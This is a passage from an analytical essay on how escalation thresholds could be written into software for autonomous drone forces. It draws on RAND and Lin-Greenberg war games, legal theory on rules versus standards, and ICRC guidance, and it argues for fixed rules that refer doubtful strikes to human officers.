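After Germany introduced poison gas in the First World War, the Allies responded with gas of their own. The RAND team points out that neither side saw the response as significant further escalation. The Allies used the same kind of weapon, but Germany's first attack had already removed the limit on using gas.

The third view accommodates this easily. It holds that escalation depends on the act (*a*), the state of the conflict (*c*) and the shared convention (*k*). On the first view, escalation depends on *a* alone, and on the second, on the adversary's belief (*b*). Software can record *a* and some of *c*, such as whether either side has already used gas. It can use *k* if somebody writes the convention down.

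A Taiwanese declaration of independence would be a speech and would damage nothing, but Beijing is extremely sensitive to the possibility. The speech's importance is hard to explain from the physical act. RAND uses this example to argue that if one side knows the other considers a threshold important, the threshold will probably become significant to both.

The third view differs from the second in practice, even if a convention is only a pair of beliefs. A convention depends on what each side expects of the other, so it usually leaves public evidence, such as a treaty or years of consistent behaviour, and it probably changes more slowly than one leader's opinion. The third view is the best account of established thresholds, but it doesn't cover every case. In 1995, the Bosnian Serbs perceived NATO's use of Tomahawk missiles as a major escalation, although the two sides had no convention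 about them. The second view is needed to explain surprises of this kind.

### Seven games about a downed aircraft

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. The following month Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The two incidents may have differed in other ways, so Lin-Greenberg designed war games in which only the aircraft changed.

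He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams. Each team acted as an American planning cell and had 30 minutes to write a response plan for a senior commander. In the scenario, a fictional country called Katunia fires a missile at an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring ally, and the wreckage falls inside Katunia. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three read that it was an MC-12 aeroplane and that its crew of four had died.

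| What the teams recommended or discussed | Drone lost (4 teams) | Crewed aircraft lost (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Military strikes on Katunia | 0 | 3 |
| An operation to recover or destroy the wreckage or recover remains | 1, "if easy" | 2 |
| A wish to weaken Katunia's forces | 0 | 3 |
| Concern that retaliation would cause unwanted escalation | 4 | 2 |
| Concern about looking weak | 3 | 2 |

If three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes no matter what they had lost, there was a 1 in 35 chance that random assignment would put exactly those three in the crewed games. The result is therefore fairly strong evidence for such a small study. The study's main weaknesses are that nobody played Katunia, the stakes were imaginary, and the players represented only one country's armed forces.

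The missile and the place were the same in every game, but the harm wasn't. Someone who holds the first view could say that the teams were simply responding to four deaths. Lin-Greenberg's follow-up survey of 158 American officers mostly answers this objection. It varied whether the pilot of a crewed aircraft died, fell into enemy hands or was rescued. The officers chose one of five responses, from no action to a limited air strike. On average they preferred stronger responses to an attack on a crewed aircraft than to one on a drone, even when rescuers had saved the pilot. Nobody died in either of those versions, so the difference must have come from how the officers regarded the attack. (They may have been reacting to the risk of death, which a missile fired at a drone doesn't create.)

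In these results, the officers' reading varied with whether the aircraft had a crew. An attacker can usually determine this from the type of aircraft, so a program can test for it. Lin-Greenberg writes in his book that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder", according to Seed Daily. A points table that has only one row for shooting down an aircraft could therefore have two, one for crewed aircraft and one for drones.

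The games also show how uncertain such a prediction would be in a particular case, since the American reaction could depend on who won an argument within the team. On one team that had lost a crewed aircraft, a cyber operations officer wanted to position forces first and strike only if Katunia's behaviour didn't change. An aviator replied, "I totally disagree," and the team recommended striking a single missile site.

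Lin-Greenberg also had to compare the teams' responses, so he ranked a strike as more escalatory than a show of force, and a show of force as more escalatory than a diplomatic rebuke. Katunia had no player who could say how it would read any of these responses. The ranking is reasonable, but it depends only on the act, which suggests that it is hard to study escalation without relying somewhere on the view that escalation lies in the act.

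His theory covers how a state reacts to losing its own drone, but not how it reacts to someone else's drone overhead. In February 2018 an armed Iranian drone flew from Syria into Israel. Israel shot it down and bombed the base it had come from. Syrian missiles then brought down an Israeli F-16, and Israel struck Syrian air defences and military positions near Damascus, according to The Forge. That a drone force has no crew is therefore a poor reason to exempt it from a limit on escalation.

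### A war game with autonomous forces

RAND published another war game in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues. In it, China, the United States and American allies all used large numbers of autonomous systems. An article from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research organisation, describes the moves. These are the main ones:

| Move | What the other side did |
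|---|---|
| Japan and the United States hold exercises near the Senkaku Islands, with their ships' missile defences fully autonomous | China watched |
| China's AI directs one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port | The United States saw no point in the move, and the blockade failed |
| China begins unrestricted submarine operations, and an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship sinks | Japan and the United States sent anti-submarine forces |
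| China shoots down uncrewed anti-submarine aircraft | Japan and the United States sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths |
| China launches a full-scale missile attack on the two fleets | The fleets withdrew out of missile range, and China declared victory |

This was a single game, with no comparison version in which the ships and aircraft had crews, so it can't isolate the effect of autonomy as Lin-Greenberg's design isolates the effect of a crew. It does give examples of signals that failed. RAND reports that players used different autonomy settings to signal resolve, but when Japan and the United States made their missile defences fully autonomous, China only watched. The Chinese players may have missed the signal, or understood it and ignored it.

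The one-ship blockade is a different problem from the one Jervis wrote about, in which leaders try to work out another leader's purpose. When an AI selects a move, there may be no purpose behind it that a human opponent would recognise, but the opponent still has to decide what the move means.

The allies accepted the loss of the cargo ship without killing anyone, but they sank a submarine after the loss of the aircraft. This fits Lin-Greenberg's caution that repeated attacks on drones could lead to stronger responses. If the Chinese forces had used the example policy, clause 2 would have held the attacks on the cargo ship and the first aircraft for human approval, since each was a new class of target. It would not have covered the blockade, which involved no strike. A human might well have approved both attacks anyway. The Sasakawa article suggests the Chinese side may have thought them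 low-risk because nobody was on board.

According to the same article, RAND concluded that escalation is less likely when humans make the decisions and machines do most of the fighting, and much more likely when machines decide and humans are exposed. In the game, the United States and Japan were closer to the first arrangement and China to the second. The safer arrangement had a military disadvantage because it left the initiative with China.

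### How people judge autonomous systems

Later experiments give a less consistent picture. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports a randomised series of crisis simulations from early 2023, in which players faced a rival great power with varying levels of AI. The rival's level of AI had no observable effect on strategy, and players tended to combine diplomatic, economic and other tools in every case. This is some evidence against the idea that AI alone changes how people read a crisis, although small studies can miss moderate effects.

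VCU, an American university, describes two large simulations that a researcher named Whyte ran with military and policy professionals. He compared crises with no AI, with AI as a decision aid, and with AI that had authority to decide. Participants hesitated, reported more uncertainty and asked for more intelligence when AI was in charge, but behaved much as people do in traditional crises when it was an aid. The two sets of results are compatible if the amount of AI matters less than whether it makes the decisions.

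This hesitation could help or harm a limit on escalation. A government waiting for more intelligence is not retaliating yet, but it may assume the worst if none arrives. People may also get used to such systems. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a 2026 roundtable, predicts that the relationship between AI and stability will change as experience grows. Whyte doubts that exposure alone will remove the uncertainty, because people are also unsure who is in command and who is morally responsible.

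People seem to assign blame differently when a machine acts. *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm*, by McManus, Mesick and Rutchick, compared reactions to identical harms by human soldiers and by robot soldiers. Participants blamed human soldiers more than soldiers who had handed their duties to a robot. As the humans became less involved, blame moved to others. A government that loses people to an autonomous strike may similarly blame the state that deployed the weapon rather than its operator, but the study measured moral blame, not threat or retaliation.

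The type of weapon matters too, even when its effects don't change. Peace Research Center Prague's *What makes a weapon too horrific to use?* summarises an experiment in which weapon type influenced Americans' judgements of military strikes even when expected civilian casualties and effectiveness were held constant, as Schelling's account of salience would predict. However, judging whether a strike is acceptable differs from working out what an enemy's strike means.

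Other research also studies the public of the country using the weapons. Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, used three survey experiments to study how a system's autonomy affects Americans' support for force, their trust in the system and the blame they place on drone operators. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) is more relevant because it surveyed 800 people in Britain, the target of the Russian nuclear threats it studied. It justifies surveying the public by citing experiments in which members of Israel's parliament were more willing to use force when the public favoured it. How the public interprets an attack can therefore affect its government's response, but surveys of the public can't replace data on how leaders interpret attacks.

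### Three claims against writing a list

People who doubt that escalation can be defined in software often combine three claims: that no list of escalatory acts is right in every context, that software lacks the inputs it needs, and that publishing a list changes what the listed acts mean. These claims need separate answers because each applies to a different kind of list.

#### No list is right in every context

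If the same act is escalatory in one context and not in another, any test based only on the act must be wrong at least once. The history of gas in the First World War is enough to prove that a list of acts without context has this flaw.

A programmer can respond by adding context to the test, for example by changing "use of gas" to "first use of gas in this war". A critic can then find another context in which the revised test fails. This could go on indefinitely, because some thresholds emerge only during a conflict. The RAND team says this happened repeatedly in the Cuban missile crisis.

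But the claim does not establish how often a list would be wrong, and a list that limits a force's own conduct can make mistakes and still be useful. Take the earlier example of 10,000 proposed actions a day, 10 of them escalatory, and suppose a list catches six of the 10 and wrongly holds 200 others. Reviewing all 206 at five minutes each takes about 17 hours of staff time a day. If the reviewers judge correctly, four escalatory actions go ahead instead of 10, and many commanders would accept that trade-off.

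This reply assumes that the list doesn't change what people propose. If officers start to treat "allowed" as meaning "safe", they may suggest riskier strikes. If the list catches 60% of escalatory proposals, its benefit disappears once their number rises from 10 to 25 a day, because it would then miss 10 a day, as many as there were without it. A force could watch for this by having people review a random sample of the strikes the software allowed.

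#### Software lacks the inputs

Software can't apply the 2008 definition directly because the definition depends on the adversary's beliefs, which humans can't observe either. According to the RAND team, Cold War analysts debated Soviet thresholds at length without settling, for example, whether Moscow would regard a nuclear attack at sea as more escalatory than conventional air strikes on the western Soviet Union. So the software's limitation doesn't show that a human would classify strikes better. But a human may have extra information, such as what an opposing general said on the telephone that morning, which is a good reason to refer doubtful cases to a person.

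A force can also give the software a model of the adversary. Analysts could estimate the probability that the adversary would consider each kind of strike escalatory, and the software could hold any strike above 5%. Once the table of estimates is fixed, independent programs would return the same answers. A state using Lin-Greenberg's results to predict how Americans would react to losing a drone would have concluded that air strikes were unlikely. When Iran shot down an American drone in 2019, no air strike followed, but only because President Trump cancelled the one he had ordered.

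Such tables might rest on very little research. NDU Press (2023) reports that Chinese military writing lacks assessments of which deterrent activities an adversary might see as escalatory. It also reports little scholarship on how the United States would interpret Chinese military AI.

A model can also fail to warn of the escalation that occurs, partly because of how the force uses it. Suppose drones propose 100 strikes that the adversary would regard as escalatory, and the model flags 90. If a human rejects all 90, the model will have helped prevent a lot of harm, but the only escalatory strikes that go ahead will be the ten it rated safe.

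An adversary can also react differently in a crisis than in the calmer periods that supply most of analysts' evidence. Lin-Greenberg cites experiments in which anger made people more willing to take risks to avenge a past harm. The force could lower its limit from 5% to 1% during a crisis, but the software would then hold more strikes, and somebody would have to decide when the crisis had begun.

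#### Publishing a list changes what the acts mean

Suppose the force announces clause 3, and one of its drones then hits a target 20 km from a listed missile base. Without the announcement, the adversary might have wondered whether the drone had malfunctioned. But it now knows that the software should have held the strike for a human, so it will probably infer that an officer approved it. The same physical act therefore looks more deliberate. A strike 60 km from the base may look more routine.

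A list of escalatory acts can change which acts an adversary regards as escalatory if the adversary knows about the list, and that change may be intended. Let *L* be a published list and *M(L)* the set of acts that the adversary regards as escalatory after reading it. The list is accurate if *M(L)* = *L*, and publishing it can sometimes make it so, just as a rule to drive on the left becomes the right one to follow because everyone knows it. But publication won't make every list accurate. If a list omits attacks on the port where an adversary keeps its nuclear-armed submarines, the adversary will still regard an attack on that port as escalatory.

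The RAND team describes governments that deliberately try to strengthen a threshold, for example by condemning or outlawing a weapon. Governments now widely treat chemical, biological and nuclear weapons as a single category, weapons of mass destruction, although their effects differ enormously. Reducing a threshold's importance is harder, because it is difficult to persuade an opponent to stop caring about something. A force that publishes a list is therefore more likely to succeed in adding a threshold than in removing one. Announcing that strikes on radars need a human's approval could help make such strikes a threshold, but announcing that they are harmless probably wouldn't reassure an adversary whose radars had been hit.

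Agreements such as the 1972 Incidents at Sea accord are a more reliable way to make a convention, because both sides commit to the same text. If a state publishes a list on its own, the adversary has to believe that the state will follow it, and usually can't inspect the software to check. The RAND team adds that most measures to reinforce a threshold also restrict the state that adopts them, which is often a reason not to adopt them.

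## Fixed rules, open standards and combinations of the two

A force that writes a list despite these objections must still decide how much to settle in advance and how much to leave to whoever is on duty. Lawyers have debated the same choice for decades, because a law exact enough to apply without much thought is rarely open enough to fit cases that nobody foresaw.

### Vehicles in the park

H. L. A. Hart, a British philosopher of law, gave the best-known example in his 1958 essay *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*. A rule that bans vehicles from a public park plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart called the clear cases the core of the word's meaning and the doubtful ones its penumbra. A judge can't deduce the answer to a doubtful case from the word "vehicle" and has to consider what the rule is for. Lon Fuller,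 an American legal philosopher, replied that purpose matters even when the word seems clear. He asked whether the rule would stop people from mounting a working army truck in the park as a war memorial.

A programmer could remove the doubtful cases by defining a vehicle as anything with wheels that weighs more than 50 kg. Any two programs using this definition would agree about every object. They would admit skateboards and a helicopter that lands on skids, but stop ambulances, many powered wheelchairs and Fuller's memorial truck. The definition would settle these cases without anyone having decided what the park is for. A park keeper would hesitate over the memorial, but the program would not flag the case as difficult.

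The term "strike" also has borderline cases. A missile that hits a barracks is a strike, but a warning shot into the sea might not be, and a drone that runs out of fuel and falls on the barracks might not be either.

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart gave two reasons for such gaps. Lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, and they haven't settled what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. Mechanical rules would suit a world with a limited number of features, all known beforehand. A limit on escalation has both problems. A government may want to avoid strikes near nuclear forces without having decided whether it would accept losing a battle to avoid them.

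### What rules and standards cost

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the American legal scholar Louis Kaplow compares the costs of the two. Rules usually cost more to write, because someone has to work out their content in advance. Standards cost more to use, because the people who want to comply, and later the courts, have to work out what they require in each case. The advantage of a rule therefore grows with the number of cases, since its content only has to be worked out once.

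Suppose experts need 10,000 hours to draft a rule that software then applies without any human work, while an officer needs half an hour to apply a standard to one proposed strike. The rule saves time overall after 10,000 ÷ 0.5 = 20,000 decisions. In general, if drafting takes *D* hours, applying the rule takes *r* hours and applying the standard takes *s* hours, the rule saves time once the number of decisions exceeds *D* ÷ (*s* − *r*).

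A drone force that proposes 10,000 actions a day would reach that point in two days. Having officers judge every action instead would take 5,000 hours a day, or 625 officers working eight hours each. Rules are therefore much more practical for decisions made at machine speed.

But most of those decisions concern ordinary strikes. If only 10 a day are escalatory, the rule takes 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, to save the 10,000 hours spent on it in the cases it was written for. That assumes one rule covers them all, yet NATO's use of Tomahawks in Bosnia and India's strike on a refuelling base near Rawalpindi had little in common except the alarm they caused. If escalatory actions come in 20 equally common kinds, and each needs its own 10,000-hour rule, the period is about 110 years, and the adversary's thresholds will have moved long before then.

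So open standards seem better for the escalatory cases, but a person or machine has to review all 10,000 actions to find the 10 that are escalatory.

A military limit also differs from Kaplow's typical case, in which people have to guess how a court will apply a standard after they have acted. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to follow rules, because they can look them up. A drone doesn't have to guess, because its software can make it wait until an officer answers, although waiting delays the force's action.

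### Adding the cost of mistakes

Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, distinguishes how finely a law separates kinds of behaviour from whether that detail comes before or after people act. People often conflate the two when they say that rules are over-inclusive and under-inclusive and that standards avoid this. A 50 km circle catches harmless strikes because it is crude, not because someone fixed it in advance. A rule could be detailed enough to cover each building inside the circle separately, while a tired officer applying a standard might reject anything that looks close.

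A rich government can pay for the extra drafting that more detailed rules require, but it can't get information that doesn't exist yet, such as how an adversary would react to a kind of strike that the adversary's leaders have never considered.

Mistakes can easily matter more than the work of drafting a rule. Suppose a rule misses four of the day's 10 escalatory actions, while officers who reviewed everything would miss only one. The officers would spend 5,000 hours to catch three more actions. That is about 1,670 hours per action, or roughly a year of one officer's work, which seems worthwhile if the action might widen a war.

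The comparison changes if delay is expensive. If holding an ordinary strike for half an hour costs the force as much as 10 hours of an officer's time, because targets move, the price of each extra catch rises to about 35,000 hours, or some 20 years of one officer's work. That could still be worth paying, but it is no longer obvious, since most escalatory actions don't start a larger war. (All these figures are invented, and nobody seems to have good real ones.)

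### Instructions computed for each case

The law professors Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett think technology will make it unnecessary to choose between rules and standards. In *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017), they predict that lawmakers will state a goal and machines will translate it into a vast catalogue of simple commands, which they call microdirectives. A driver, for example, would be given a speed calculated for that driver, road and weather. The instruction would be as clear as a fixed speed limit and as well suited to the circumstances as a duty to drive reasonably.

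If this worked for escalation, an officer could instruct the system to avoid provoking the adversary, and it would output "hold" or "allow" for each strike. Because its content would be set before the strike, a fixed version of the prediction model would be a rule in Kaplow's terms, though an extremely complicated one.

The idea is much more plausible for roads than for wars. Millions of people drive every day and the authorities record most serious accidents, so a model can learn which speeds are dangerous. Historians have records of only a few hundred international crises, and experts often disagree about how to label the events in them. An adversary also has a strong incentive to mislead the model by appearing calmer or angrier than it is, a problem that doesn't arise with road conditions.

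Someone also has to state the goal precisely enough to optimise. A system instructed only to avoid escalation would rule out every strike, so it also needs a rule for how much risk a given military gain justifies. This is Hart's point about incomplete aims, and it applies however well the system predicts. Casey and Niblett themselves ask how such instructions would affect people's practice in making ethical decisions. An officer who has followed computed answers for years may judge poorly when the model fails.

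### Place, purpose and duration

Patell and Guest argue that a ban on first strikes (preemptive attacks designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation) poses a much harder classification problem than a geofence, which only requires a weapon to determine its location. To obey the ban, a weapon has to determine whether its own side is already under attack. Its operators might want to feed it false evidence of an attack so that it will fire, and the enemy might want to hide a real attack so that it stays locked. While negotiating the criteria, each side would also have an incentive to argue for conditions that it privately knows how to fake. An enemy can fake a drone's position too, but that problem is narrower and easier to check for.

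An exact definition can still miss important cases. The War Powers Consultation Act of 2014, a US bill that never became law, defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation involving members of the armed forces that lasts more than a week or that the president expects to last that long. Patell and Guest point out that a first strike with new AI-derived technologies could fail both conditions, since it might involve no service members and end in much less than a week. The definition might not cover an attack in which autonomous weapons destroyed another country's forces in an afternoon.

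One repair is to drop both conditions and cover any use of force, but then shooting down one stray drone would count as a significant armed conflict. The other is to leave "significant" undefined, which would probably cause the same kind of argument that "hostilities" has caused over the 60-day clock. The two conditions, a count of days and the presence of troops, were decent proxies for war as the drafters knew it in 2014.

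### The Red Cross position

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) makes the fullest case for human judgement in its October 2025 position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*. The paper concerns whether attacks are lawful, not whether they are escalatory. The ICRC argues that humans must make the legal assessments, and that these assessments depend on context and values and resist "being entirely reduced to a quantitative formula".

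Its examples raise difficulties similar to those of defining escalation. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base for profit keeps legal protection from attack, but one who steals them to help the enemy loses it during the theft. A camera would record the same scene in both cases. The meaning of a white flag also varies by state. Belgium and France are among the states that treat it as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a wish to negotiate.

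The paper combines fixed rules with human judgement. People who activate an autonomous weapon usually don't know exactly what it will hit, or when, so the ICRC says they must assess every possible strike in advance, across the whole area and period of operation. They can do that only if the possibilities are few. The ICRC therefore recommends fixed limits on targets, area, duration and number of engagements, and wants these weapons used only where civilians are absent. Setting these limits first narrows the possibilities enough for a human to apply the standard once, before launch.

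A commander could use the same method to manage the risk of escalation. A commander who limits a group of drones to six strikes over two hours, along one 20 km stretch of the front, can realistically consider beforehand whether any strike they might carry out would alarm the adversary.

The ICRC's proposed limit on targets, however, doesn't work as a rule for avoiding escalation. It would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as weapons, military radars and warships, because their legal status rarely changes. That makes sense for protecting civilians, but early-warning radars and nuclear-armed submarines are also military by nature, and they are among the worst possible targets for a force that wants to avoid escalation. A force needs one list for protecting civilians and another for avoiding escalation, and it should hold a strike that fails either.

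### When no human can answer in time

An anti-ship missile flying at 300 metres a second arrives about 67 seconds after a radar detects it 20 km away. An officer who needs half an hour to apply a standard cannot respond in time, so the ship has no defence without a rule written beforehand. Navies have long accepted automatic defences against incoming missiles, usually with a human watching who can stop them.

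Engineers who protect computer networks have the same problem. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes that an accountable person define a set of actions that the machine may take on its own at speed. Any other action needs approval first, and if it can't wait for approval, the machine can't take it. The actions in the set must be reversible within a time that the organisation can tolerate, such as blocking an address for an hour. The paper makes a design argument and reports no experiment, but the reversibility condition is useful because it shows how little of a drone force's work would qualify. Turning back, keeping a distance and temporarily jamming a signal might meet the condition, but hitting a barracks does not.

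Shooting down an incoming missile isn't reversible either, so it needs a different justification. It destroys an uncrewed munition over or near one's own ship, and few adversaries would regard that as a new stage in the war. Destroying the launcher that fired the missile may kill the launcher's crew on the adversary's territory, and can usually wait at least a few minutes.

The deadline also has to come from the threat, not from the force's own choices. The incoming missile leaves the ship little time, but a drone circling an undefended depot is under no time pressure except what its own side created. The ICRC argues that choosing an autonomous weapon doesn't excuse its user from precautions that would have been feasible with another weapon. By the same reasoning, a force that buys drones that act too fast for anyone to supervise can't then claim that there was no time to ask.

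### A wide rule that triggers referral

For most strikes, the best arrangement is probably a fixed rule that refers suspicious cases to a human, who then applies an open standard. The rule should be deliberately over-inclusive, because referring a harmless strike takes only half an hour, while an escalatory strike that the rule misses goes ahead without human review. A rule that forbids strikes outright should be narrower, because it blocks every harmless strike it catches.

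It shouldn't be unlimited, because the cost per catch rises steeply. The table assumes that officers recognise every escalatory strike they see.

| Rule | Escalatory actions referred, of 10 | Ordinary actions referred, of 9,990 | Officer-hours a day | Extra hours per extra escalatory action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 6 | 200 | 103 | 17 |
| Wide | 9 | 1,000 | 505 | 134 |
| Refer everything | 10 | 9,990 | 5,000 | about 4,500 |

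Moving from the narrow rule to the wide one seems worthwhile, but reviewing every action to avoid missing any escalatory ones probably isn't, unless the conflict could turn nuclear.

The example policy already refers strikes to a human, but it doesn't tell that person what to decide. A revised version could widen each test and attach a question to it:

| Clause | What the software checks | What the officer decides |
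|---|---|---|
| 1. Border | Whether the route or impact crosses a line on either side's map, with a margin for position error | Would the adversary see this as widening the war? |
| 2. New class | Whether the target is new on a list that also records contents, such as bombers at an airfield | Does this target matter to the adversary in a way that earlier ones didn't? |
| 3. Nuclear forces | Whether the target is within 10 km of a listed site or serves a nuclear function | Could the adversary take this for the start of an attack on its nuclear forces? |
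| 4. Score | Whether the strike exceeds a daily cap, a monthly cap or a cap on any one dimension | Has the campaign changed in kind since the last review? |

Only the left half of the table is machine-checkable. The 15 factors that Mazarr and colleagues wrote for policymakers made poor software tests, but they would be a good checklist for the right half. An open standard also resembles how some adversaries decide, since governments often keep their thresholds vague and settle them case by case.

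Suppose a proposed drone strike would hit a fuel depot 8 km from a store of nuclear warheads. Under clause 3, the strike is referred to the officer. She refuses it because she knows that the adversary put its missile forces on alert that morning, which isn't in the software's data. On a quieter day she might approve it as proposed, or approve it with changes, such as a slower weapon, a different hour or a call on the hotline beforehand. A rule that can only block or allow a strike can't produce any of these changes.

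The officer's decisions can also improve the rule. If officers keep refusing strikes on a port, someone can add it to the list, much as courts turn a vague standard into firmer law through precedent. She should record her own view before she sees a recommendation or score from the software, because Ghanem warns that people who read the software's output first no longer judge independently of it. She will still know that something triggered the referral, but also sending her some strikes that triggered nothing would keep her from treating a referral as a verdict.

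### Too many referrals

The wide rule produces about 42 referrals an hour. If each takes an officer half an hour, 22 officers on duty can just keep up. Referrals will tend to surge in the weeks when careful judgement matters most. If a crisis raises referrals by half, the queue grows by 19 an hour. After 12 hours, about 230 strikes are waiting, and the newest will wait more than five hours for review.

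A force may be tempted to shorten reviews in a crisis, because the same 22 officers could clear the load at 21 minutes per review without anyone announcing a change of policy. If reviews keep getting shorter, at some point the officers are no longer applying the standard. Ghanem argues that approving every action at high volume breeds complacency and catches fewer errors than checking a sample of actions within well-drawn limits. He recommends openly widening what the machine may do alone, and recording who decided to do so, instead of letting reviews become less thorough. His evidence comes from automation in general, not military targeting, but the mechanism is familiar enough that a force should expect it.

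Widening those limits is risky because most strikes can't be undone. Before doing that, a force could reduce the number of strikes its drones propose, or move clause 3 referrals to the front of the queue. It could also let old requests lapse, so that a drone has to propose the strike again with current data.

If a clause seems useless, its record may justify narrowing it, but the record has to be long. When officers have approved 300 referrals in a row, and judged each one properly, the share they should refuse is probably below 1%. At 200 referrals a day, narrowing the clause could still let through nearly two escalatory strikes a day.

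The policy also has to specify what happens when no officer responds to a referral. If a clause has flagged a strike, the default should be to hold it. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, as Patell and Guest describe it, UN sanctions returned automatically a set time after a complaint of serious non-compliance unless the Security Council voted to continue the relief. If a force set up referrals the same way, so that a strike went ahead unless an officer objected within 60 seconds, an overloaded staff would let through strikes that nobody had looked at.

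### When the link is down

A drone that has lost contact can't refer flagged strikes to a human. The simplest rule is that those strikes stay on hold until the link returns, and that the drone goes home or disarms itself after a set time. A 1907 treaty similarly required certain naval mines to become harmless once their users had lost control of them. The ICRC recommends that autonomous weapons destroy or neutralise themselves where effective human supervision isn't feasible.

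Strikes that no clause flags are harder, because some of the tests depend on what the rest of the force is doing. The map and the list of nuclear sites are on board and go out of date slowly. An old record of target classes already struck is fairly safe, because the force mostly adds classes, and a drone that hasn't received an addition will hold more strikes than necessary. The exception is a class that someone has just removed, for example after a ceasefire.

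The main problem is keeping a shared score when drones lose contact. If five drones are cut off and each has a record of 10 points left for the whole force, they could use 50 between them. The force can prevent this by giving each drone 2 points before take-off and deducting all 10 from the common total until the drones report back. The cap then holds even if the link fails, but no drone can carry out a 9-point strike alone. That restriction seems right, since a human should probably review a strike of that size.

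Jamming that cuts the link will often degrade satellite navigation too, so the margins at borders and around listed sites have to widen when the link is jammed. The adversary can also easily protect a sensitive target by jamming the area around it. Some commanders will therefore want drones to fire whenever they lose contact. But then the adversary could remove the human from the decision by jamming the link, and an officer could do the same by switching off his own radio.
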